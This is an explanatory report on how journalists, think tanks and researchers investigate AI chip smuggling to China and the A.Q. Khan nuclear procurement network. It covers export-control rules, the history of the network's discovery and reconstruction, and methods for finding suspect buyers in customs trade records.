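# Tracing smuggled AI chips and illicit nuclear procurement: how journalists and think tanks investigate each

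## What is controlled, what counts as diversion, and who investigates

Under export controls, governments require firms to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. The controls apply mainly to arms and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. People outside government have given sustained attention to two kinds of controlled goods: equipment that can enrich uranium for a bomb, and processors that train and run artificial intelligence. Buyers who expect a licence to be refused go through intermediaries, and journalists, think tanks, charities and private individuals try to trace them. These investigators lack a state's powers to search, seize or compel. Their investigations of nuclear procurement began decades before those of AI chips. The best-known subject of the nuclear work is the network that A.Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's centrifuge programme, built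 to supply Pakistan and later used to sell to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### From the chip designer to the data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, performs a very large number of simple multiplications at once, and developers link thousands of them to train a single large model. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The chips then usually go into servers. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a server from the American company Supermicro that holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

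Large customers may buy directly from the server maker, while smaller ones buy from a distributor or from a reseller that the distributor supplies. The buyer may want the servers for its own work, or it may be a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI servers. The servers end up in a data centre, which may belong to another firm that provides only the space, power and cooling. Nvidia may have no contract with most of these companies, and the organisation that finally uses the chip can be four or five sales and leases away from Nvidia.

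Grunewald and Aird describe two ways to exploit the supply chain. Smugglers can set up many shell companies, which are registered but do little or no business of their own, and place small orders with distributors in several countries. Or they can run a genuine cloud provider as a front company, whose visible business hides whom it buys for. The provider can then order in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker and send much of the delivery on to China. Bulk orders bring in more chips per seller, but the seller vets the buyer more strictly.

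### The American controls on chips for China

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, started requiring a licence to send certain chips to China. The rule covered chips that came close to or exceeded Nvidia's A100 in both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with a slower interconnect. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the thresholds so that a slower interconnect no longer exempted a chip, and both models then needed a licence. It also extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

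The main measure since then has been total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores roughly 16,000. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored far lower and sold legally until the government restricted it too in April 2025. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the government cleared the H20 again about half a year before it cleared the much stronger H200, so the ban lasted only until mid-2025.

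President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025 and said the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. BIS put the decision into law on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). Officials would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 is not. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume that went to American customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States first. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips re-exported to China from another country.

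In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing itself was holding back imports because it wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, and it let the first deliveries through only in August, case by case (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. Nvidia gave no public reason (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*), and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

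An H200 in a Shenzhen server room was strong evidence of smuggling in 2024, but in December 2026 it might have come in under licence, so investigators who find one have to show which route it took. A B200 could not have come in under licence, because Washington has not cleared it for China.

In its latest change, on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Firms with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. Before the November change, a Malaysian company with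 no Chinese parent could generally buy H100s without a licence. So for much of the trade that investigators now study, no official examined an application naming the end user, and checking was left to the seller.

### Centrifuge parts and the lists that cover them

A gas centrifuge separates two kinds of uranium atom that differ slightly in weight. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers want around 90 per cent. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum at about a thousand turns a second. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them in groups called cascades.

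Each centrifuge needs many precise parts. The P2, the more advanced of Pakistan's two early models, has roughly 100 different components, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006). Libya ordered 10,000 P2s from the Khan network, or about a million components. The plant around them needs pumps and gauges to hold the vacuum, frequency converters to drive the motors, and systems to feed the gas in and draw it off. A country making its own centrifuges also needs machine tools, furnaces and maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Pakistan's industry could not supply these things in the 1970s, so Khan bought them abroad, mostly in Europe. Albright and Hinderstein found that Pakistan still depended on foreign spares and special materials three decades later.

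States that make nuclear-related goods coordinate their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The group keeps one list of items made specially for nuclear use and another, dating from 1992, of dual-use goods that meet stated specifications. A vacuum pump, for example, is listed only if its intake is at least 38 centimetres across and it meets set figures for pumping speed and vacuum. Member governments write the lists into national law, and an exporter of a listed item must apply for a licence and usually supply a signed statement from the end user.

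Buyers can avoid list-based controls by ordering goods that fall just below the listed specifications. Albright and Hinderstein note that much of the workshop equipment Libya received was not necessarily on the dual-use list but could still make centrifuge parts, particularly because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions. Governments try to close this gap with catch-all rules, which require a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knows they are meant for a weapons programme or has been told so by the authorities. These rules depend on what the exporter knows, and a procurement network (the buyers, agents, makers and shippers who together obtain controlled goods) takes care to hide the goods' purpose from the exporter.

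### What counts as diversion

Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared to the seller or licensing authority. Goods can be diverted whether or not they needed a licence, and some breaches of export law involve no diversion. Four cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

A trader in Singapore who buys a server of H100s for a local customer and ships it to China under false papers has diverted it under any definition of the term. Falsely describing the cargo is a separate offence that conceals the diversion. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) collects cases, in some of which the cargo was described as tea or toys. Even if the seller knew the real destination all along, the goods still went somewhere other than the place named to the authorities.

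Suppose the server stays in Malaysia and its owner, a neocloud, rents it to a company in Beijing. This is not diversion, because the chip remains at the location listed in the export documents. Whether the rental is lawful is a separate question, and the answer changed in November 2026. For years BIS advised that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing. Chinese firms rented capacity, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them.

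Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. That is about 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across data centres that operate as one linked system, and to operators that take on Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Operators that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

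As of early December 2026, small rentals to Chinese customers remain generally legal and large ones need permission. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered such rentals, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* openly mocks that claim and Morrison Foerster calls it contestable. BIS had also backed a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it already had them.

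However the law changes, keeping rental and diversion separate is useful in practice. Investigators can use a customs entry or serial number to show that a machine has moved, but not to identify who is logged in to a machine that hasn't.

The third case is a Chinese-owned company that buys AI servers inside the United States. American licence rules cover exports, re-exports from abroad and transfers within a foreign country, so a domestic sale ordinarily falls outside them. No export or diversion occurs while the company runs the servers in Texas, as it told the seller it would, but shipping them to Shanghai later would be both. If the company had bought the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, it would have needed a licence from the start. BIS restated that requirement on 31 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), amid an argument over whether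 it had ever lapsed. The domestic purchase is harder for outsiders to see because no customs record exists until the goods leave.

In the last case, a European firm sells a vacuum pump to a university, which passes it to a centrifuge workshop in the same country. This is diversion because the university named itself as the user when it placed the order, even though the country on the papers is correct. It would still be diversion if the pump were too small for the control list and the exporter needed no licence. The exporter may have done nothing unlawful. Because the pump never crosses a second border, trade records would show an ordinary sale of laboratory equipment, and the evidence has to come from the university, the workshop or their correspondence.

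### Who investigates

Governments rely on export controls to keep chips out of China, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to detect diversion through third countries. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three cases reported in the press, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. BIS also has few people to look for diversion, so outsiders do some of this work.

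The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington has been the most prolific think tank on the nuclear side. Its founder and leader is the physicist David Albright, who co-wrote the 2006 study of the Khan network. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published a book-length dossier on nuclear black markets in 2007. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control tracks suppliers and suspect buyers, and runs a website on Iran's weapons programmes.

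The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington non-profit that searches large collections of trade and company records, has worked on both AI chips and nuclear goods. Its nuclear studies include a 2020 map of South Asian supply chains drawn from millions of trade records. *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* describes that map and was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which partnered with C4ADS on a later study.

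The chip investigators are newer to this work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many chips smugglers take to China. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles figures on the world's AI chips and data centres. Newspapers and news agencies have done much of the original reporting. By June 2025 CNAS counted six outlets that had independently reported evidence of large-scale chip smuggling. Its own account draws on work by *The New York Times*, *The Information*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters, whose reporters interviewed Chinese chip sellers and followed individual orders worth more than $100 million.

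## How the Khan network came to light: discovery and later reconstruction

Journalists had been writing about A.Q. Khan for a quarter of a century by the time he confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Exposing a procurement network can mean discovering it or reconstructing it. Investigators discover a network when they learn that it exists and who belongs to it while it is still trading and can still be disrupted. They reconstruct it when they work out afterwards who made, sold and shipped what. Seized cargo, police interviews and customers' admissions help with reconstruction, but outsiders such as journalists and think tanks rarely have any of them while the trade is going well. The reporters who interviewed Chinese chip sellers were attempting discovery. In Khan's case, outsiders discovered a good deal about his buying for Pakistan, but spies and international inspectors uncovered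 most of his selling, which outsiders then reconstructed.

### Buying for Pakistan

Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 for FDO, an engineering firm that served the European uranium enrichment consortium Urenco. In 1979, a secret Dutch government inquiry established how he had gained access to centrifuge designs. Some reports on making centrifuge parts needed translating into English, and Khan volunteered his wife to do it and took the classified papers home, according to a press article on the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland (2004). The inquiry's members concluded only that he had "possibly" acquired one of the modern designs, although their annexes left no doubt that he had.

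Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, tried to warn the Dutch authorities. On 9 September 1976 he told officials that Khan had asked him the year before to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. By then Khan had been back in Pakistan for nine months. The Dutch government recounts Veerman's statement in a document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, its website for official publications. FDO dismissed Veerman in 1978, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The man who saved the world from Pakistan* (2021), and the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found that the firm had given a false reason.

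The public first heard of Khan in 1979. West German television broadcast a programme on the Pakistani project that spring, and the *Washington Post* named him as the engineer who had left the Dutch enrichment plant with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant" (quoted in Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). The Dutch government admitted a security lapse. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that Pakistani officials claimed there was no such person. They also denied that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had paid for Pakistan's plant, so Libya was already publicly rumoured to be a financier 18 years before its first large purchase from Khan.

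The lists of subcontractors were valuable because Khan meant to buy a plant in pieces. Other governments that wanted bomb material had tried to buy whole facilities, and from the mid-1970s Washington pressed suppliers to stop selling them. Khan's buyers worked through embassies, front companies, false end users and Pakistanis living abroad. One of Khan's main suppliers was Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend from his student days. *The Unmaking of a Nuclear Smuggler* (Hibbs, 2006) reports that Slebos served the network for more than 25 years. Slebos claimed to have dealt with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. Nobody has checked that figure, and as a salesman he may have exaggerated, but it gives an idea of how many firms could have noticed something.

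American officials knew a great deal about this. In 1981 someone leaked a secret cable that the State Department had sent to the US embassy in Ankara. It was about a covert group of Turkish companies that bought American electrical equipment and diverted it to Pakistan's weapons programme. Senator John Glenn read from the cable in Congress that October. Leonard Weiss, who worked for Glenn on nuclear matters for more than two decades, recounts the episode in a 2010 review of Albright's book *Peddling Peril*. He writes that Washington sent Turkey more than 100 diplomatic protests about the trade over the following decade, with no result.

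In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of stealing enrichment secrets and sentenced him to four years in prison, according to AFP's *Dutch Businessman Defends Nuclear Exports To Pakistan* (2005). The conviction was overturned on appeal. An attentive newspaper reader in the early 1980s could therefore have known Khan's name, his former workplace, how he bought equipment and several of the countries he bought from. His purchasing continued for years afterward, so the network was discovered while it was still operating.

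### Selling to Iran, North Korea and Libya

Khan found his first major foreign customer, Iran, in 1987. In the late 1980s he and his colleagues also published articles in technical journals containing centrifuge details that Western governments kept classified. Albright and Hinderstein came to think only in hindsight that the articles may have advertised what he was willing to sell.

Western intelligence agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s. In November 1991 Mark Hibbs reported in the newsletter *Nucleonics Week* that German intelligence investigators had concluded that Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea, had obtained uranium-melting know-how from Pakistan. Hibbs was reporting what agencies had found, so his readers learned of the re-exports because officials had traced them first and somebody was willing to talk. Albright wrote about Iran's programme in the *Bulletin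 of the Atomic Scientists* in 1995. In 2004 Sharon Squassoni of the Congressional Research Service cited Hibbs's article in the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*.

The best early evidence of Khan as a seller came from Iraq. In October 1990, with Iraq under embargo for invading Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraqi intelligence that Khan would provide a bomb design, help with enrichment and buy materials through a company he owned in Dubai. In a one-page memo, the officers judged that he wanted money. Staff of the weapons programme feared a sting operation and advised asking for a sample, which they later said never came. UN inspectors found the papers in 1995 at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, raised them with both governments, and Pakistan and Khan denied everything.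 Albright and Hinderstein base their account on the documents. According to Weiss, *Newsweek* was the first to report the offer.

So eight years before Khan's network fell, inspectors had written evidence that he was offering to sell. But the evidence was only of an offer, with no delivery, and the inspectors could not compel Pakistan to answer.

Evidence on North Korea was weaker. By the late 1990s intelligence agencies had indications that Khan had helped its centrifuge programme, and a Pakistani official later reportedly said that North Korea had ordered parts between 1997 and 2000. Pakistan's government investigated in 2000 at Washington's request. Investigators noticed large deposits in the bank accounts of scientists from Khan's laboratory, and Pakistani intelligence officers raided a plane Khan had chartered to North Korea but found nothing on it. President Pervez Musharraf forced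 Khan out of the laboratory in 2001. That June the *Financial Times* reported American worries that retired staff of Pakistan's nuclear agency were spreading its technology, including to North Korea.

Libya made its first major purchase in 1997, buying 20 assembled centrifuges and 200 more. It received two centrifuges of the newer type in September 2000 and ordered 10,000 of them. American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000, but the public did not have that information. Squassoni's notes cite several press reports from before 2003 on Pakistan's dealings with North Korea and Iraq, but none on sales to Libya.

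### The break-up of 2003 and 2004

In February 2003 IAEA inspectors saw Iran's centrifuges for the first time and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive modifications. That September the agency's board asked all countries to help explain Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein call that phrase diplomatic code for Pakistan in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005). After withholding information about its suppliers for months, Iran admitted in October that some were foreign. According to Squassoni, Khan had apparently written to his Iranian clients urging them to destroy some facilities and tell the inspectors that their Pakistani contacts were dead.

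Working separately from the inspectors, the American and British governments decided early in 2003 to close the network down. In early October, with Italian and German help, they diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya, to an Italian port and removed centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory. They missed other parts on board, supplied by workshops in Turkey, which the ship carried on to Libya. Libya later handed them over. Western intelligence seems to have known about the Malaysian supply line but not the Turkish one.

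Libya renounced nuclear weapons that December and gave the IAEA a largely credible account of what it had bought. It also handed over bomb designs, reportedly in two white plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. In early 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, telephoned Musharraf. Powell later recalled warning him that Washington had learned so much that it was "going to go public with it". Khan was soon in custody, and on 4 February he confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan placed Khan under house arrest and let the IAEA question him only in writing.

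Squassoni concludes that Khan's clients brought him down, since Iran and Libya talked. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies gave much of the credit to British and American intelligence when he testified at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007). The two explanations are fairly compatible, because Libya announced its decision after the seizure and Iran talked under pressure from inspectors. Neither Squassoni nor Fitzpatrick credits a journalist or a think tank with supplying the decisive information.

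Weiss contrasts the official account with one that the reporter Seymour Hersh published in the *New Yorker* in March 2004. According to Hersh, Gaddafi had wanted to make peace with the West for years, and his own side gave British and American intelligence the details of the shipment, which would make the seizure closer to a staged operation than to an intelligence coup. Hersh relied on former CIA officials and on men close to Libyan intelligence. The missed Turkish parts are hard to reconcile with his version, since a government giving up its own cargo had little reason to hold some of it back. They do not refute it, because Gaddafi may have told only part of what he knew or may not have known what was in each crate. Weiss thinks a judgement may have to wait for more information from the Libyans.

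### Rebuilding the network from its remains

After February 2004, outside researchers had material that nobody outside government had seen before. The notes to Albright and Hinderstein's 2005 article list IAEA reports on Libya and Iran, a public statement by the Malaysian police, a South African engineer's sworn statement, the Iraqi memos, newspaper reports and interviews with anonymous officials. With this material, they could trace the parts Libya had ordered back to their makers.

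Papers and information from Libya pointed to about half a dozen main workshops across Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Each made the parts that suited its machines and staff. The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, made aluminium parts and accounted for 15 per cent of all the components meant for Libya, including those the Americans and British seized. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies from European parts. A South African company, Tradefin, built the equipment for moving gas in and out of the plant. The workshops typically imported their metal and machinery and sent finished goods under false end-user certificates to Dubai, where others repacked them for Libya. Libya also bought a complete workshop to make spares or additional machines. Most of the workshop's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy, by way of Dubai.

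One component shows how hard the network was to see from any single country. In his 2006 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Prepared Statement of Mr. David Albright*, Albright said that a trading company in Singapore ordered raw material on behalf of Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. Tinner, his brother and his father allegedly arranged for an unsuspecting Swiss firm to make it into a part. The part went to Turkey, where another member of the network built it into a motor, and the motor went to Dubai and on to Libya aboard the *BBC China*. Each firm was selling to another company in an ordinary trading country and, if it asked, was given a plausible story about the use.

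Police found evidence that the intelligence agencies had apparently missed. In September 2004, almost a year after the seizure at sea, South African officers raided the Tradefin factory outside Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel processing system for the Libyan plant, packed in 11 freight containers. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004) described a previously undetected arm of the network. Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for an enrichment plant, and his sworn statement became one of Albright and Hinderstein's main sources on South Africa.

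Perhaps a dozen organisers and brokers ranked above the workshops. The most important after Khan was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan in Dubai whom investigators identified as chief organiser and "money man" for the foreign sales. The Malaysian police published an account of his role and detained him, but by early 2005 they had not let the IAEA question him.

Nobody has settled how large the network was. Albright estimated in 2006 that 50 people had actively taken part, while Fitzpatrick counted about 40 publicly named associates. The chairman of the 2007 hearing spoke of at least 30 companies and middlemen in ten countries, but a South African diplomat put the number of countries at 30 to 40. RUSI's *The Khan network* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said Khan had negotiated with people in 20 countries. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, since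 a country may have been home to a conspirator, an innocent supplier or only a port that goods passed through.

The reconstruction is also much better supported for some customers than for others, which can be easy to miss when a single narrative covers all three. Libya opened its stores to inspectors, who could compare its statements with the goods. Iran admitted to some deals and disputed others, and in 2006 the IAEA was still questioning its dates. For North Korea, Albright and Hinderstein base a claim about designs, sample machines and lists of suppliers on an interview with one anonymous official, and they say that little information exists.

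*Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, covers Khan alongside the secret procurement of about a dozen countries over several decades. Fitzpatrick edited it after 26 years at the State Department. The dossier draws on the IAEA, the press and conversations with experts in government and business, but warns that much of the open information was fragmentary or ambiguous and that some countries were reluctant to share what they knew. It blames weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that if they refused an order, somebody else would fill it.

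Dutch campaigners relied less on what officials told them in confidence. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004), published by May 2004, three months after the confession, traced Khan's years in the Netherlands and the deliberate and unwitting help he had from former teachers and colleagues. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel then used the Dutch freedom of information law to get the secret 1979 inquiry and its attachments. Its *WOB* page lists the documents, including Khan's letters to former colleagues and a summary of FDO's business with Pakistan. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper and Mian, 2007) used such papers to follow Slebos's exports over 30 years. Readers can check a released file more easily than an unnamed official's account, but the Dutch state kept this one closed for decades, so it was unavailable while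 the trade was running.

All these researchers faced gaps in the evidence that more work could not easily fill. Members of the network had time to destroy records, and Albright and Hinderstein suspect that early publicity about the *BBC China* prompted some of them to do so. Pakistan would not tell investigators which goods it had bought from the network for its own programme. Without that information, nobody could be sure whether parts the workshops made but Libya never received had gone to Pakistan or an unknown customer, or had never been delivered.

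American secrecy also got in the way. Swiss prosecutors asked Washington for help with the Tinner case in 2005, and Albright helped them write to a senior State Department official. A year later, Albright told Congress that nobody had acknowledged the letter and that he found this difficult to understand. Weiss's 2010 review suggests a reason. The Tinners had become CIA agents and helped unravel part of the network, and the US government opposed their prosecution.

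### The dispute over Pakistan's role

Khan said in his confession that no government official had authorised the sales. Almost no outside experts fully accept this. Squassoni points out that the army was widely believed to control the weapons programme and that Pakistan's export rules exempted agencies of its defence ministry. Khan himself alleged that former army chiefs had known. One of them, General Mirza Aslam Beg, denied knowing of any aid to Iran. Benazir Bhutto said that between 1988 and 1990, when she was prime minister, military officials and scientists had approached her several times wanting to export nuclear technology, and that her policy forbade it.

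Other evidence suggests that Khan ran his own business. The bank deposits look like private profit, and a government that directed every sale is unlikely to have raided his plane. Libya's large order also went to workshops outside Pakistan, which would have made it easier to hide from Pakistani authorities. A Federation of American Scientists (FAS) note on Christopher Clary's 2005 thesis describes an enterprise that grew out of the state's own purchasing network in the 1970s and 1980s and then escaped state control.

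The International Institute for Strategic Studies concluded in its dossier that Khan had been both a government agent and a businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances", and that Pakistan's leaders should have known what he was doing. Mian, a physicist and critic of nuclear weapons, suspects that the leaders chose not to ask so that they could deny everything if Washington confronted them.

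Weiss goes further and sees considerable evidence that the highest levels of the Pakistani government approved the network. He faults Albright for calling Syria a threat in *Peddling Peril* but not Pakistan. He also complains that the book refers to unidentified sources 95 times and that these sources tend to present themselves and their agencies favourably. He argues that the chapter on Libya follows the account of the former CIA director George Tenet and leaves out Hersh's. The book also passes over Washington's decision after 1979 to tolerate Pakistan's programme for the sake of the war in Afghanistan.

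Weiss is not neutral, since his former employer was among the loudest critics of that policy and he complains that the book leaves out Congress. He concedes that Hersh also used anonymous sources, and he praises Albright's description of the network's companies and brokers as the best part of the book. His objection matters most for claims about what governments knew and intended, because the officials Albright interviewed were describing their own conduct, and much less for claims about a workshop that police have searched.

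The dossier's middle position fits the evidence best, and the mixture probably differed from customer to customer. Albright and Hinderstein think the Pakistani government most likely knew about or approved the sale to North Korea, which supplied Pakistan with missiles. The question remains open mainly because Pakistan let no outsider interview Khan.

### What outsiders knew before 2003, and whether it mattered

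The *Washington Post* reported on Khan in 1979. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for Norway's defence research establishment, notes that Pakistan's imports from Europe had long been public, but that people could only speculate about where other countries got their technology until Khan confessed. At *Shopping for Bombs*, a 2006 event on a book about Khan at the Carnegie Council in New York, the presenter said that until very recently only "a select few" had known of his existence. That is closer to the truth if it refers to his sales.

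Before 2003, the public knew of Khan, his theft and some of his suppliers, and had seen several credible reports that Pakistani know-how was reaching other countries. It did not know about Libya's order, the workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa, or Tahir's central role in Dubai. No outsider could have pieced these facts together from the newspapers, and the agencies that knew some of them kept them secret.

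Publicity had some effect early on in the Netherlands, where the government admitted its lapse, held an inquiry and put Khan on trial. It had less effect in Washington. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, as its law required, but offered to restore it within nine months because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Aid then continued until 1990, although American officials who opposed it leaked details to the press through the 1980s and Glenn spoke against it repeatedly in the Senate. One intelligence officer in the Bush administration told Hersh that the government had "had every opportunity" to stop the network 15 years earlier. If he was right, more reporting of the same facts would probably have made little difference, because the people with the power to act already knew them.

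In the Netherlands the record is slightly better, because the authorities did act, though slowly. Stop Wapenhandel's *Slebos case reveals failure of Dutch and EU nuclear non-proliferation policies*, the press release for Slijper's report, finds that they often acted only after revelations by foreign intelligence services or investigative journalists. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Slebos over shipments made between 1999 and 2002, two decades after the first newspaper reports about Khan, whom he was supplying.

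## Shipment records: finding suspicious trades in customs data

Each time Urs Tinner's motor part crossed a border on its way to Libya, customs would ordinarily have recorded a sender, a receiver and a description of the goods. Outsiders can now buy many such records from data firms, sometimes within days of a shipment, and search them while the trade is still going on.

### What a trade record contains

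A trade record is a single entry drawn from a customs declaration or a bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for cargo. *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*, a 2017 Wisconsin Project paper on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes the main commercial databases. One of them, PIERS, has American records from 2003 onward and adds new ones daily. Users can search by the sender's or receiver's name and address, the ship and voyage, the ports along the way, and the cargo's weight and description. Customs declarations often add a quantity, a declared value and an HS code, the international number for a class of goods.

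ImportGenius' sales page *University of Wisconsin* gives an idea of the quality of customs data. It lists 32 shipments to the university between November 2006 and July 2025, with the Japanese firm Hamamatsu Photonics as the leading partner. It describes the latest cargo as "laboratory equipment", misspelled. An analyst can learn who sold to whom and when, but not whether the crate held a microscope or a vacuum pump.

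Coverage varies widely by country. Another provider in the Wisconsin Project's paper offered records from 13 Latin American countries, the United States, India, Russia and the Philippines, but not from Pakistan, China, Malaysia or Vietnam. Researchers therefore buy from several firms, and by 2021 C4ADS held more than 800 million records from ten providers. A country's records also name its foreign trading partners, so a Hong Kong exporter can appear in Pakistani import data even if nobody sells Hong Kong's own records.

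Margolin and Bukharin (2020) point out in *Trick of the Trade*, a C4ADS study, that smugglers who avoid customs leave no entry in these databases, and that in rare cases corrupt or politically motivated officials misreport or omit shipments. Export licences are not public, so an outsider who finds a shipment of controlled goods can seldom tell whether it was illegal.

### From millions of entries to a few leads

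Analysts clean the company names first, because shippers and clerks spell them in many ways. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) gives the made-up example of a Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd. that also appears as Big Tech Electric. Simple software can standardize "Co., Ltd." and "Company" but can't match the shortened name, so analysts use fuzzy searches, which accept near matches, and compare addresses. In its work on Pakistan, C4ADS converted every address into map coordinates to investigate companies that shared a site.

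Investigators then match the cleaned names against companies already known to buy for a weapons programme. The usual sources are the US Entity List and Japan's End User List, which also gives the type of weapon that concerns the Japanese government for each company. On its own, this check finds only companies that somebody has already identified.

To find other suspect companies, analysts look up every foreign supplier that has shipped to a known one, then every other customer of those suppliers in the known company's country. Arterburn and colleagues call this zooming out and zooming back in. It works because few firms supply specialised equipment, so a programme that sets up a new front company will often keep buying from the same suppliers.

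Filtering by type of goods is of limited use because customs codes are designed for collecting duties and statistics, while control lists define goods by technical specification. Christopher Nelson, a former analyst at both BIS and the IAEA, explains in *Improving Strategic Trade Detection and Classification through Machine Learning* (2021) that a controlled item can travel under any of several customs codes, and one code can cover several controlled items and many harmless ones. For instance, the code for vacuum pumps does not depend on intake size, although a 38-centimetre intake puts a pump on the nuclear list. Arterburn and colleagues found product codes of little use for discovering new companies.

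Analysts can partly make up for this by dividing the declared value by the quantity and comparing the result with what the described goods normally cost. Nelson observes that controlled goods tend to be technically sophisticated, so they often stand out by their high unit prices, small quantities and particular trading partners.

Finally, they rank the remaining companies, for example by how many suspect suppliers each one uses or how much of its trade goes through them. Human researchers then investigate the companies at the top of the list, using company registers, property records, social media and satellite images. A company on the list is only a lead at this stage and may turn out to be doing legitimate business.

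### C4ADS on Pakistan and India

Margolin and Bukharin applied this method to more than 4 million Pakistani trade records and 122 million Indian ones. For Pakistan, they began with American and Japanese government lists, which together named more than 100 organisations, and traced the trade of 55 known to have bought for nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. The 55 had received goods from 955 foreign suppliers. Adding the suppliers' other Pakistani customers produced a network of 3,080 companies and 35,872 shipments.

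That was too many to investigate, so the researchers kept only the 33 foreign suppliers that had shipped to at least two of the known companies. They then examined the products, addresses and corporate connections of the Pakistani firms that also bought from these 33 but had not appeared on any list or in earlier reporting. This left 46 companies that C4ADS considered at high risk of buying for the nuclear programme.

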